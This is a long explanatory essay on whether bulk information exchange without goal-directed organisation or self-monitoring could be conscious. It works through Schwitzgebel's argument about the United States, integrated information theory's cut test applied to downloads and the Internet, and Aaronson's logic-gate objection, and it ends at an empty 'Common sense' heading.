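# Can Information Exchange Without Goal-Directed Organisation Be a Stream of Conscious Experience?

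## The question and the terms it needs

A mental state is a conscious experience if there is something it is like to have it. There is something it is like to have a toothache or taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a bowl of soup. Many philosophers and scientists are materialists. They think a person has experiences because the matter in the brain has the right organisation, though they disagree about which organisation that is.

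Neurons pass enormous numbers of signals to one another, but exchanging information, in whatever quantity, may not be enough to give a system experiences. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) addresses this in a few lines of *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He writes that a simple computer download, even one of 10^17 bits per second or more, "presumably wouldn't by itself alone do the job" of producing a stream of conscious experience. The information presumably also needs some organisation "in the service of coordinated, goal-directed responsiveness", and the system may need "some sort of sophisticated self-monitoring" as well.

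These lines come from the part of the essay where Schwitzgebel asks what is special about brains. His larger aim is to persuade materialists that the United States, as a single entity made up of people, probably has its own stream of experience. He has just estimated that Americans exchange information on roughly the same scale as the neurons in a brain, and he expects readers to object that this is the wrong type of exchange. He uses the download example to concede that type matters, then names the two further properties and claims that the United States has both.

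Schwitzgebel gives no separate argument for the concession, and his purpose doesn't require one, because the United States would qualify more easily if sheer quantity were enough. He made this point in his June 2012 draft, where he wrote that on such a view the country is either conscious already or could become so with a few changes, but he later cut the sentence. He grants the extra conditions with two uses of "presumably" and one "maybe", so a reader who wants to know whether they are necessary has to look for evidence elsewhere.

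Schwitzgebel changed the wording over ten years. In the June 2012 draft, the last condition is only "some sort of ability of the system to monitor itself". By November of that year, in a second draft of *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, he had changed it to "sophisticated self-monitoring", and he kept that phrase in the July 2014 manuscript and the published article. The 2022 draft of his book *The Weirdness of the World* (Princeton University Press, 2024) gives the size of the download as "a hundred trillion bits per second" (10^14), a thousandth of the earlier figure.

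Little depends on the exact number. It probably comes from estimates of the brain's computing capacity that Schwitzgebel cites in the June 2012 draft, which run from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second. The original figure for the download matches the top of that range. The later figure matches the bottom, and also his count of the connections in a human brain (10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each). Instructions per second, connections and bits per second are different quantities, and he offers no conversion between them, but either figure makes the download about as big as a brain by some measure.

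The change to self-monitoring matters more. A laptop that slows its processor when a sensor detects overheating has some ability to monitor itself. "Sophisticated" presumably rules the laptop out, but Schwitzgebel gives no measure of sophistication, so it is unclear what else the word excludes. He also does not always include the "maybe". Replying to a critic in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) lists self-monitoring first among his examples of plausible materialist criteria, without a hedge.

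### Three claims in one passage

The passage contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- **Quantity:** no amount of information exchange is sufficient for a stream of experience.
- **Goals:** organisation for goal-directed responsiveness is necessary.
- **Self-monitoring:** some sophisticated form of self-monitoring may be necessary.

A condition is necessary for something if that thing never occurs without it. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn, though a room full of oxygen may hold no burning candle. A condition is sufficient for something if it guarantees that thing. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle, though many rectangles are not squares.

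The download supports only the claim about quantity. Even if everyone agrees that it has no experience, the reason might be that it has no goals, that it has very little feedback, that it has nothing resembling perception or memory, or that its parts hardly depend on one another. Someone could therefore agree that the download has no experience and still think that goals have nothing to do with experience.

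Meeting necessary conditions for consciousness, even all of them, does not show that a system is conscious. François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, takes the argument about nations to rest on the claim that most plausible forms of materialism must accept a certain degree of functional and behavioural complexity as sufficient for consciousness. That claim is much stronger than anything in the lines about the download. A system might pursue goals and monitor itself with great sophistication and still lack something else that experience requires.

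### The terms

**Conscious experience**, or phenomenal consciousness, has no agreed definition in terms of measurements, component concepts, or causes and effects. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example instead. He asks the reader to look at the page, pinch the back of a hand, silently hum a tune, and notice what these experiences have in common. He contrasts them with mental states that lack this property, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from light on the retina, or knowing that pomegranates are red while not thinking about it. People sometimes also use "conscious" to mean being awake or having self-knowledge, but these are separate matters.

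A **stream of experience** is a succession of experiences that one subject has together and continuously. Someone who hears a bell while seeing a light has both as parts of one larger experience, which continues into the next. A system might conceivably have brief, isolated experiences that never join up in this way. Denying that a download has a stream is therefore a weaker claim than denying that it has any experience, and Schwitzgebel's wording commits him only to the weaker claim.

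**Information** here has the sense that the engineer Claude Shannon gave it in 1948. It measures how much uncertainty a signal removes. If a source X takes each of its possible states with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the states. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a source with 1,024 equally likely states has ten. The information that a receiver Y carries about X is the drop in uncertainty about X once Y is known:

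I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

A perfect wire that transmits coin tosses carries one bit per toss. If noise flips 11 per cent of the results at random, the wire carries about half a bit per toss. The formula does not depend on what the tosses are about or on whether anyone uses them, so a film and a string of random digits can have the same information content.

The formula also measures only correlation. Two radios tuned to the same station share a lot of information, though neither affects the other. **Information exchange** requires one part's state to affect another's, which an investigator can test by changing the first and seeing whether the second changes.

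**Integration** is the degree to which a system's parts affect one another so that the whole cannot be split without loss. It can stay at zero while exchange grows. Two downloads over two separate cables move twice as many bits as one, but describing them as two unconnected systems leaves nothing out. IIT, one of the theories described below, formalises this test.

**Goal-directed responsiveness** is flexible adjustment of a system's behaviour to its circumstances so as to reach or keep certain states. For example, a rat on its way to food goes round a wall that would stop a rolling stone. There is no sharp line for how simple a system can be and still qualify. Schwitzgebel remarks in his 2026 book that a liberal enough definition of intelligence includes even a flywheel, since it stores and releases energy to smooth out changes of speed, and a definition of goal-direction can become too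 broad in the same way. In his essay on the United States, his comparison is with small mammals, which suggests that he had something much more sophisticated than a flywheel in mind.

**Self-monitoring** means that a system tracks its own states and uses the result to guide what it does. A machine that only logs its temperature does not qualify, because it does not use the log to guide its behaviour. Self-monitoring does not require a concept of self or any feeling of being someone.

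### Four theories

According to Schwitzgebel, global workspace theory is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, and its two best-known competitors are probably higher-order theory and integrated information theory. Recurrent processing theory is also relevant here because it concerns the direction in which signals travel.

According to **integrated information theory** (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness is a system's irreducible cause-effect power over itself, regardless of its outward behaviour. The theory's measures of integrated information are called phi (Φ or φ), and a system that can be split into parts without loss scores zero.

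According to **global workspace theory**, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, planning and speech, which can then use it. Information that stays within one process remains unconscious.

**Recurrent processing theory**, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, ties experience to signals that travel back from later stages of sensory processing to earlier ones. On this view, a feed-forward system, whose signals only run forward from input to output, would have no experience.

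According to **higher-order theory**, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Someone who saw a red light without representing themselves as seeing it would see it unconsciously.

The claim about quantity is true on all four theories, since each requires a particular structure and none requires a number of bits. The theories differ on the claims about goals and self-monitoring. IIT requires neither as such, so a system without them could score highly. Recurrent processing theory also seems to require neither, at least if feedback within the senses is enough. Global workspace theory comes closer to supporting the claim about goals, because broadcast makes a content available for use, although a system could in principle broadcast contents without pursuing anything. Higher-order theory comes closest to supporting the claim about self-monitoring, but it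 requires a representation of one's own mental state, and a processor's temperature reading probably doesn't qualify.

### Separating the properties

A healthy waking adult has a highly integrated brain that exchanges a lot of information, and he or she also pursues goals and monitors his or her own states. A download has the information exchange but little of the rest. Comparing the two cannot show which of the differences matters for consciousness, just as a drug trial cannot show which of four pills worked if every patient took all four.

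More useful cases have some of these properties without the others. Someone could build a lattice of logic gates that is highly integrated but has no task. A small controller can pursue a goal and track its own errors while exchanging very few bits. A case refutes the claim that a property is necessary for experience only if it has experience without the property, and the claim that the property is sufficient only if it has the property without experience.

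Either way, someone has to establish whether experience is present. People can usually give some evidence by saying afterwards what they felt, even if their memories are imperfect. Because a system like a lattice can't give such reports, any judgement about it has to rest on intuition or on a theory that may itself be in dispute.

There are good reasons not to rely on intuition here. Tononi has defended the idea that a single photodiode could have one bit's worth of consciousness. Most people find that absurd, but their reaction is no substitute for testing his theory. Schwitzgebel, whose conclusion about the United States is at least as strange, warns in the 2014 manuscript that "our sense of strangeness is no rigorous index of reality".

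Intuitions may also respond to the wrong feature of a case. In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) argues that people's untutored idea of a conscious being requires it to be simple, that is, not composed of other things. If he is right, a network of computers seems unconscious partly because its parts are visible, and it would still seem so however well it pursued its goals. Adleberg (2013) raises a related suspicion in the thesis *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, whose subtitle states that mechanistic understanding inhibits mentalistic understanding. In the classic example, from the eighteenth century, Leibniz imagined walking around inside an enlarged brain as if it were a mill. He thought that a visitor who saw only the machinery would not be inclined to attribute consciousness to it. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel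 offers materialists the reply that the scale is misleading and that intuitions about the mill deserve no trust.

That reply applies to the download too. A description of a download mentions only machinery, and our confidence that the download feels nothing may come partly from the description. The verdict could still be correct, and all four theories give some support to the claim about quantity behind it. The claims about goals and self-monitoring have much less support. In his 2026 book, Schwitzgebel lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and goal-directed responsiveness is not among them. The nearest entries are "flexible integration", the capacity of an experience to interact with a subject's other thoughts and experiences, and "luminosity", which on one formulation means that experiences inherently represent themselves. He argues that neither introspection nor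 conceptual analysis can reveal which of the ten, if any, consciousness requires.

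## A bulk download and the Internet

Real downloads involve a little more than moving bits from one machine to another. They are therefore not the pure case of information exchange they appear to be, and this affects what the example can show.

### What happens in a file transfer

Suppose someone downloads a one-gigabyte film to a laptop. Most downloads run on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for moving data between two computers, or on newer protocols with similar features. The transfer goes roughly like this:

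1. The two computers exchange a few short messages to open a connection, and the laptop requests the film.
2. The server splits the film into about 685,000 packets of up to 1,460 bytes each. It numbers them and attaches a checksum to each one, which is a short number computed from the packet's contents.
3. The laptop recomputes each checksum on arrival. If the two numbers differ, something has corrupted the packet, and the laptop discards it.
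4. The laptop sends back acknowledgements that state how much of the film has arrived without gaps. These are small, typically one or two per cent of the size of the film in total.
5. The server keeps a copy of everything the laptop has not yet acknowledged. If an acknowledgement is overdue, or several in a row point to the same gap, the server sends the missing packet again.
6. The server speeds up while acknowledgements arrive promptly and slows down when packets go missing, because losses usually mean that a link on the route is overloaded.

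The download satisfies both conditions that Schwitzgebel adds, if they are read loosely. The server adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances so that the laptop ends up with a complete copy of the film. It also records what it has sent and when, and uses that record to determine what it does next. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the server and the laptop share a stream of experience.

One way to repair the example is to remove the return traffic. Some secure sites transfer data this way using data diodes, which have a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so data can physically travel in only one direction. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived, so it usually adds redundant data that the receiver can use to rebuild lost packets. Removing the redundancy and the checksums as well leaves only a series of bits that one machine sends and another stores.

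One could instead keep the real download and tighten the conditions. Schwitzgebel's wording allows for this, since he asks for "sophisticated" self-monitoring and for responsiveness on the level of a small mammal. But then the download no longer illustrates what happens when goals and self-monitoring are missing. It shows at most that a tiny amount of each is not enough, and it doesn't show how much would be.

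The idealised version isolates information exchange better, so the calculations below use it. The real version is still a problem for anyone who thinks a feedback loop or an error signal is enough to give a cable experiences.

### The photodiode and the camera

IIT holds instead that the download lacks the integration needed for consciousness. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) introduced this idea with two thought experiments.

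In the first thought experiment, a person faces a blank screen that switches on and off, and says "light" or "dark" each time. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, faces the same screen and beeps when it lights up. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi attributes the difference to the number of alternatives each can distinguish. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one of them yields one bit of information. The person would enter a different state for every frame of every film ever made, so seeing plain darkness rules out an enormous number of other experiences, whether or not the person thinks about them.

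A large number of alternatives isn't sufficient, however, as the second thought experiment shows. An idealised one-megapixel camera has a sensor chip made of a million photodiodes. If each has two states, the chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to a million bits, and it too would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Tononi assumed that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. His explanation is that the photodiodes don't affect one another. Cutting the chip into a million separate photodiodes wouldn't change how well the camera works, whereas disconnecting the parts of the brain that support consciousness is disastrous.

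The idealised download is like the camera. An observer can add up its bits to get a huge total, but no bit affects any other.

These thought experiments explain the theory better than they support it. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, argues that Tononi gives no valid argument, beyond his own intuition, that the experiences a person is not having matter so much to the one they are having. The things compared also differ in several properties at once, as a person and a download do, so someone who thinks that goals are essential to experience can agree with every verdict Tononi gives and still reject his explanation.

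### What IIT requires of a physical system

IIT's proponents have a second line of argument, which starts from experience itself. They list six properties that they take to be true of every possible experience, and call these axioms. For each axiom they state a postulate, a matching requirement on the physical system that has the experience. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, give them in roughly this form:

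- Existence: there is an experience. The system must be able to make a difference to something, and something must be able to make a difference to it.
- Intrinsicality: the experience exists for itself. The system must make and undergo these differences within itself.
- Information: the experience is the specific way it is. The system's current state must select a specific cause and a specific effect.
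- Integration: the experience is a single whole. The system must select its cause and effect as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to what separate parts do.
- Exclusion: the experience is definite, with this content and no more or less. The system must be a definite set of units.
- Composition: the experience has structure, such as a red triangle to the left of a blue square. Subsets of the system's units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap.

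None of the six mentions behaviour, goals or self-monitoring. The postulates also don't follow from the axioms by logic alone. Someone might agree that every experience is unified but think the unity comes from what the brain represents, not from how its parts affect one another. Exclusion matters a great deal for the Internet. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), which defends some parts of the theory and criticises others, notes that exclusion is not obvious from introspection but calls it a reasonable assumption.

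### The cut test

IIT tests whether a system is integrated by comparing it with a version in which some of the connections no longer work. A simplified form of the test needs only two units, A and B, each either on or off.

First suppose that B copies A and sends nothing back, as in the idealised download. An experimenter sets A on or off by tossing a coin and looks at B one step later. One bit passes from A to B at each step, as with a perfect wire that transmits coin tosses.

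The experimenter cuts the connection from A to B and feeds B random noise instead. A's state then gives no information about B's, so this cut loses 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A loses 0 bits, because B was sending nothing to A. The test takes the smaller of the two losses, so the one-way copy scores 0.

If A and B copy each other, each cut loses 1 bit. The smaller loss is 1, so the pair scores 1.

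For a larger system, the experimenter considers every way of dividing the units into two groups and cuts the connections between them one direction at a time. The score is the smallest loss from any of these cuts. A million parallel one-way lines still score 0, because nothing returns along any of them. A million separate loops, each made of two units that copy each other, score 1 individually but 0 together. The experimenter can put one loop in the first group and the rest in the second, which leaves no connection between the groups to cut.

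A million cables that each carry 100 gigabits per second would together carry 10^17 bits per second, the figure in Schwitzgebel's article, and would still score 0.

Arranging the same two million units in a ring, where each unit copies its neighbour, makes them one integrated system. Any division of the ring cuts at least one connection in each direction. Dividing it into two arcs cuts only one each way, so the whole ring scores 1 bit, the same as a single pair.

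| System | Bits copied per step | Smallest loss from a one-way cut | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B copy each other | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A million one-way lines | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A million separate loops | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One ring of two million units | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows a different kind of measure, which subtracts what the parts can do separately from what the whole can do. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) used a measure of this type in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, based on how much a system's present state reveals about its previous state. In the one-way copy, B's present state reveals A's previous state, which is one bit. Neither unit alone reveals anything about its own past, so the whole exceeds its parts by 1 bit and the one-way copy gets a positive score. Tononi's 2004 formula gives the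 same results for both pairs because it adds the losses in the two directions, whereas the later test takes the smaller one.

Under early versions of IIT, each one-way line in the download would be a tiny integrated system, but under later versions none would be. The download as a whole scores 0 on every version because its lines are separate from one another.

Describing the server and the laptop as two large units does not avoid this result. If the whole server counts as one unit with 2^n possible states, and the laptop as another unit that copies it, the pair appears to integrate n bits. Balduzzi and Tononi discuss a system of this kind and reply that the large units are artificial, because they contain n separate lines with nothing connecting them. Even if the large units were allowed, the redescription would fail on the current test, because one unit copying another is still a one-way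 copy.

The file's contents make no difference either. Balduzzi and Tononi describe three logic gates that together score 3 bits, then attach three units that copy the gates' outputs, as a camera might take a snapshot. The three gates still score 3 bits, but the system of all six units scores 0. By the same reasoning, streaming a perfect recording of a person's brain activity to a disk would not make the disk part of anyone's experience.

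A real download with acknowledgements would score slightly higher than the idealised one. Nothing the laptop sends back alters the film stored on the server, so any system that includes the stored film can be cut without losing anything and scores 0. Only the small loop of counters and timers that tracks the packets could score above 0.

The full calculation in IIT is more complicated. Marshall and colleagues divide the system into two or more parts and cut the inputs to each part, its outputs, or both. For a given cut, the loss on the effect side is

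φₑ = p log₂(p / p′),

where p is the probability that the system's current state gives to its most strongly specified next state, and p′ is the probability of that same state after the cut. For a unit that copies another perfectly, p is 1 and p′ is ½, which gives the 1 bit found above. A similar formula covers causes, and the smaller of the two results counts. To find the weakest point fairly, Marshall and colleagues divide each loss by the largest loss that a cut of that kind could produce, and then report the undivided loss at that point.

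These refinements can change the scores. In the pair that copy each other, cutting one connection loses 1 bit out of a possible 1, and cutting both loses 2 out of a possible 2. The proportions are equal, and the current rules break ties in favour of the larger loss, so the pair should score 2 bits instead of 1. The zeros don't change. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a system scores 0 unless it is strongly connected, meaning that a signal could travel from any unit to any other along the directed connections. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) keeps the directed cuts and the search for the weakest point.

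All of these results are about diagrams. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and that it isn't well defined for systems whose future depends on their past as well as their present state. A real cable is made of atoms that push and pull on one another in both directions. IIT's score of 0 applies to the download as a pattern of copying, and there is no equivalent result for the copper, glass and silicon.

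### Could every bit have an experience?

The discussion so far assumes that a bit has no experience of its own. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers explored the possibility that it does. He treats experience as a basic feature of the universe, like mass or charge, and proposes that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. Gabora's *Amplifying Phenomenal Information* (2002) summarises the idea as the possibility that any information state that exists physically also exists as an experience. This is information in Shannon's sense, so it doesn't need to mean anything to anyone.

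Chalmers's best-known example is a thermostat, which has three relevant states that lead to heating, cooling or no action. He suggests it might have three correspondingly simple experiences. He doesn't think it would have thoughts or a sense of self, or that its experiences would be anything like feeling hot or cold. To make the idea seem less absurd, he imagines moving down a scale from people to dogs, mice, fish and slugs, and on to the simplest systems that process information. Experience presumably becomes simpler along the way, but it is hard to say where it would vanish.

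If the principle applies without restriction, each memory cell on the laptop's disk would have one of two extremely simple experiences, depending on whether it holds a 0 or a 1. At 10^17 bits per second, the download would produce 10^17 new experiences every second.

The argument from the scale is weak, because a gradual decline in one thing can produce a sudden change in another. Water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. Experience might likewise need a minimum level of complexity, even if nobody can say in advance what that level is.

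The principle also seems to put experience almost everywhere. A brick's temperature depends on its surroundings and affects them, so the brick carries information in Shannon's sense, and so does each half of it. Chalmers recognised the problem and left open whether to accept this result or look for a further condition that picks out the right information. Organisation for goal-directed responsiveness could be that condition, so a restricted version of his principle is compatible with Schwitzgebel's suggestion. Gabora reports another candidate from William Seager, who holds that the information must have meaning. A random string on a disk would presumably fail that test, and it is debatable whether a film that nobody is watching would pass.

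Chalmers also considered a weaker version of the view, on which simple things have only "proto-phenomenal" properties. These produce experience when something like a brain organises them in the right way, but they are not themselves experiences. On that version, a download could contain all the ingredients of experience without having any experiences.

It is hard to see how anyone could test either version, because a thermostat with three simple experiences would switch the heating on at the same temperature as one with none.

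#### Many experiences and one stream

Even if every bit had an experience, it would not follow that the download has a stream of experience. William James gave the classic illustration in 1890, and Tononi and Koch (2014) repeat it in *Consciousness*. Twelve men are each told a different word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. However closely the men stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Philosophers call the general difficulty of getting one experience out of many the combination problem.

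A download seems a weaker candidate for a single experience than James's men, who could at least talk to each other. Its bits don't interact, so it is unclear what could join them into one experience. They don't join up over time either. In a stream of experience, what someone experiences now affects what they experience next, as when the start of a melody changes how the following note sounds. In the idealised download, each arriving bit depends only on what the server sent, not on the previous bit. Successive frames of a film resemble each other, but that resemblance was in the file before the transfer began.

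Gabora accepts Chalmers's principle and tries to solve the combination problem by adding that a system is conscious to the extent that it traps and amplifies information. Her first model is a transparent sphere, which she says lets light in more readily than out, so that light builds up inside. The optics don't support this, because a ray that enters a uniform sphere from outside always reaches the far surface at an angle that lets part of it escape, and the fraction that escapes there equals the fraction that got in. Her later examples, such as sets of molecules that help to produce one another, are real cases of parts that sustain each other. But they show only how processes can become closely connected, and someone who doubts that experiences combine will ask why close connection should merge experiences.

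IIT solves the problem by definition, using the exclusion postulate. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest integrated information has an experience. In Tononi and Koch's example, two people talking form a partly integrated system because each affects the other, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the conversation. The same rule allows very small subjects. Tononi and Koch accept that a photodiode connected to a one-bit memory would have a trace of experience, a bare distinction between "this" and "not this". *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes this circuit as a detector that switches on a second unit, which then makes the detector more sensitive to light at the next step. The two therefore affect each other much as A and B do in the two-way case.

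On IIT, then, a million such loops would have a million separate, minimal experiences, and nothing would experience them all. Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory implies that systems of this sort fill all of space and time, most of them so simple that they amount to what IIT's proponents call "ontological dust". This seems to conflict with Tononi and Koch, who say that consciousness is not everywhere and that a heap of sand has none. They disagree partly about whether a grain of sand has zero integrated information or only very little. Either way, the heap has no experience of its own, and neither would the download. The claim that no quantity of information exchange is sufficient for a stream is therefore consistent even with views on which traces of experience are almost everywhere.

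### The Internet

The Internet is a harder case than a single download because its traffic runs in every direction and it has many more feedback loops. The neuroscientist Koch has suggested several times that it might be conscious. In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), he starts by estimating that several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each contain about 10^18 transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain. Newer figures in a 2013 interview, which Carvalho (2014) reposted to a mailing list, raise the total to at least 10^19.

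Koch told Slate that it might already feel like something to be the Internet, and that a conscious Internet might experience a large power failure as a kind of pain. But he does not think the count is enough, because a system also has to be connected in the right way. In the later interview, he says that whether the Internet is more complex than a brain depends on how integrated it is. The possibility that it is conscious does not worry him. In 2024, Nautilus listed the conscious Internet among his distinctly speculative ideas.

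The transistor count is weak evidence. A transistor is a switch that usually affects only a few others, while a synapse is a connection whose strength changes with use, so we learn little about how the two systems work by comparing the totals. The count also has the same problem as the download, because a warehouse full of unconnected computers could contain just as many transistors.

#### What the connections are for

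The philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply to Slate is close to Schwitzgebel's point about goals. Dennett agreed that the Internet has suitable material and connectivity, and that it could in principle be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it extremely unlikely to have any consciousness now. He said the connections in brains "are deeply organized to serve specific purposes". People designed the Internet for quite different purposes, and he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had ended up with the architecture a conscious mind needs. In the same article, the physicist Sean Carroll argued similarly that natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations, and he saw nothing comparable that would push the Internet towards consciousness.

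Both arguments are about probability. Neither would rule out consciousness if the Internet happened to have the right architecture, so they only indirectly support the view that goal-directed organisation is necessary. They are also compatible with the view that experience depends on integration rather than on goal-directed organisation, and that brains evolved to be integrated because integration is useful.

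The Internet's connections mostly serve its users' purposes. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski observed that the net answers only the questions people think to ask it, and wondered whether it might one day ask its own. Software now makes many requests that no person typed, such as those for automatic updates or for indexing the web. But each program has its own narrow task, and it is hard to identify any goal of the Internet as a whole.

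The best candidate is probably keeping data moving. When a cable breaks, routers (the machines that pass packets along) send updates to neighbouring routers, and traffic shifts to other routes. When a link becomes overloaded, thousands of servers slow down, as the server with the film did. This flexible behaviour tends to preserve a certain state, and it depends on the network monitoring itself. It is also very decentralised, since each router adjusts its own table of routes using updates from its neighbours, and no part of the network has a map of the whole. Whether that counts as coordinated depends on how much coordination Schwitzgebel's condition requires, and the same question will arise for a nation.

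On global workspace theory, the purposes matter less than how widely information is broadcast. A web page is available to anyone who requests it, but most pages reach only a few machines at a time. A widely shared news story is somewhat more like a conscious content, though generally the people who read it, rather than the machines that display it, make use of it.

#### Point-to-point switching

Under IIT, whether the Internet is conscious depends on how its machines affect one another, and its design tends to keep their effects apart. A router reads the address on a packet and sends it towards one destination. Ideally, the many exchanges passing through the router don't affect each other, since a film should look the same whatever the neighbours are downloading. This makes the Internet closer to a million separate loops than to a single web in which every part influences the rest. Some influence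 remains because exchanges share cables, so one heavy download can slow down another. The Internet would therefore probably score above 0 on the simplified test, but a cut that mostly separates one group of exchanges from the others would lose relatively little.

This reasoning has a gap, because IIT takes into account what connections could do as well as the traffic they are carrying now. Tononi and Koch hold that even silent neurons contribute to an experience if they are able to fire. Nearly any two computers on the Internet could send each other a message, so idle connections might contribute something too. Nobody knows how to do the calculation for a system of that size.

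Tononi and Koch base their argument on hardware instead. If the basic units are transistors, each one directly affects only a few others, and they suspect that even a single computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low scores. If no large integrated system exists within one computer, there is little reason to expect one that spans billions of them. And if some smaller part of the network did score higher than the whole, then by exclusion that part would have the experience, not the whole.

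Tononi and Koch allow that the answer could be different if each computer counted as one unit. Suppose that every computer sent out a signal while it was on, and that each became more or less likely to stay on depending on how many signals it received from the others. They think someone could in principle arrange such a network to have high Φ, although they add that the Internet certainly does not work like this at present. The computers would not need to do anything except switch one another on and off. IIT could then imply that a network with no use has a rich experience, while the Internet that billions of people rely on has little or none. This is nearly the reverse of what Dennett's argument would suggest.

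## A lattice of logic gates with no task

A large lattice of simple logic gates can be highly integrated while it does nothing useful and pursues no goal. If it has experiences, experience does not require goal-directed organisation. If it has none, integration is not sufficient for experience, and IIT is wrong.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends the second view in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). He judges IIT by whether it solves what he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem" of working out which physical systems are conscious, not by whether it explains why anything has experiences at all. Such a theory should at least get the clear cases right. Aaronson argues that IIT gets them badly wrong, because it assigns more consciousness to some trivial calculations than to people.

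### Aaronson's calculation

Aaronson uses Tononi's early form of the cut test, which adds the results for the two directions. If a system's n units form two groups, A and B, the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B), is the number of bits of uncertainty that setting A at random creates in B's next state. The total for that division is

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

A small group can't send or receive much information, so cutting off a single unit always seems to lose little. To correct for this, Tononi divided each total by the number of units in the smaller group and looked for the split with the lowest result. The system's score is the undivided total, Φ(A,B), for that split.

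Aaronson's example is a rule that multiplies the list of values by a Vandermonde matrix, modulo a large prime. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix is i^(j−1). Every group of outputs then depends on every group of inputs as much as their sizes allow. The system only evaluates a polynomial at n points, using the n input numbers as its coefficients. Reed-Solomon codes, which CD and DVD players use to correct errors, rely on the same calculation.

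The formula runs into trouble here, because every division gives the same lowest result and so there is no single score. Aaronson gets round this by keeping only the first half of the matrix's rows and using each one twice. An even split is then the weakest point, and

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. He points out the irony that he had to make the system less integrated to give it a definite high score, and he takes this as a sign that the measure is fragile. With n at about 10^14, which he thinks existing computers could manage, the score would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

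Aaronson considers two objections. One is that each gate in a real circuit connects to only a few others, not to billions. He replies that sparse wiring can still integrate information very well if it forms an expander graph. In such a network, any group of gates, up to some fraction of the total, feeds into a proportionally larger group, and three wires per gate can be enough. He doesn't prove that such a circuit would have a high Φ, but he is confident that someone could build one that did.

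The other objection is that the calculation runs from input to output and stops, and a system without feedback scores 0 on current versions of IIT. Aaronson solves this by repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input, which adds feedback but still gives the system no task.

### How the score grows with size

Tononi replied that a network of this kind would be conscious, and that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which is not an expander, would be conscious too. An XOR gate outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so a single random input makes its output random.

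Suppose n gates form a square with √n gates per side, and each gate reads its immediate neighbours. A straight cut through the middle leaves √n gates along the edge of each half. Randomising one half therefore creates √n bits of uncertainty in the other, and adding both directions gives 2√n bits.

With 10,000 gates, the middle cut loses 200 bits. Cutting off one corner gate loses only 2 bits, but that is 2 bits per gate in the smaller group, compared with 0.04 for the middle cut. The middle cut is therefore the weakest point, so the grid scores 200. In a single line of gates, the middle cut loses 1 bit in each direction, however long the line is. In an expander, the loss grows in proportion to the number of gates.

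| Number of gates | Line | Square grid | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 bits | 20 bits | proportional to 100 |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | 200 bits | proportional to 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 bits | 2,000 bits | proportional to 1,000,000 |
| 10^14 | 2 bits | 2 × 10^7 bits | proportional to 10^14 |

The grid's score has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as gates are added. To reach 10^14 bits, a grid would need about 2.5 × 10^27 gates, which is hundreds of millions of times Koch's higher estimate for the number of transistors on the Internet. Nobody knows what a brain would score, but it might be far below 10^14 bits, in which case a much smaller grid would score higher.

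These figures come from the early formula. In the current theory, the quantity of consciousness is capital Φ, the sum of the φ values of the causes and effects that a system's parts specify and of the overlaps between them. Barrett and colleagues accept that this total also grows without limit as a two-dimensional grid gets larger, even if every gate is off.

### The argument and its disputed premise

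Aaronson's argument has three premises:

1. According to IIT, the more integrated information a system has, the more conscious it is.
2. A large enough network of simple gates has more integrated information than a human brain.
3. No such network is more conscious than a human being.

If all three are true, IIT is false. But Aaronson denies only that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, and allows that it might be one necessary condition among several. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that a good theory should also include higher-level processes that can interrupt automatic ones and so, in a sense, reflect on them. This is close to Schwitzgebel's condition about self-monitoring.

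Tononi accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He gave his reasons in a response, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, and Aaronson answered them in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014).

#### Common sense

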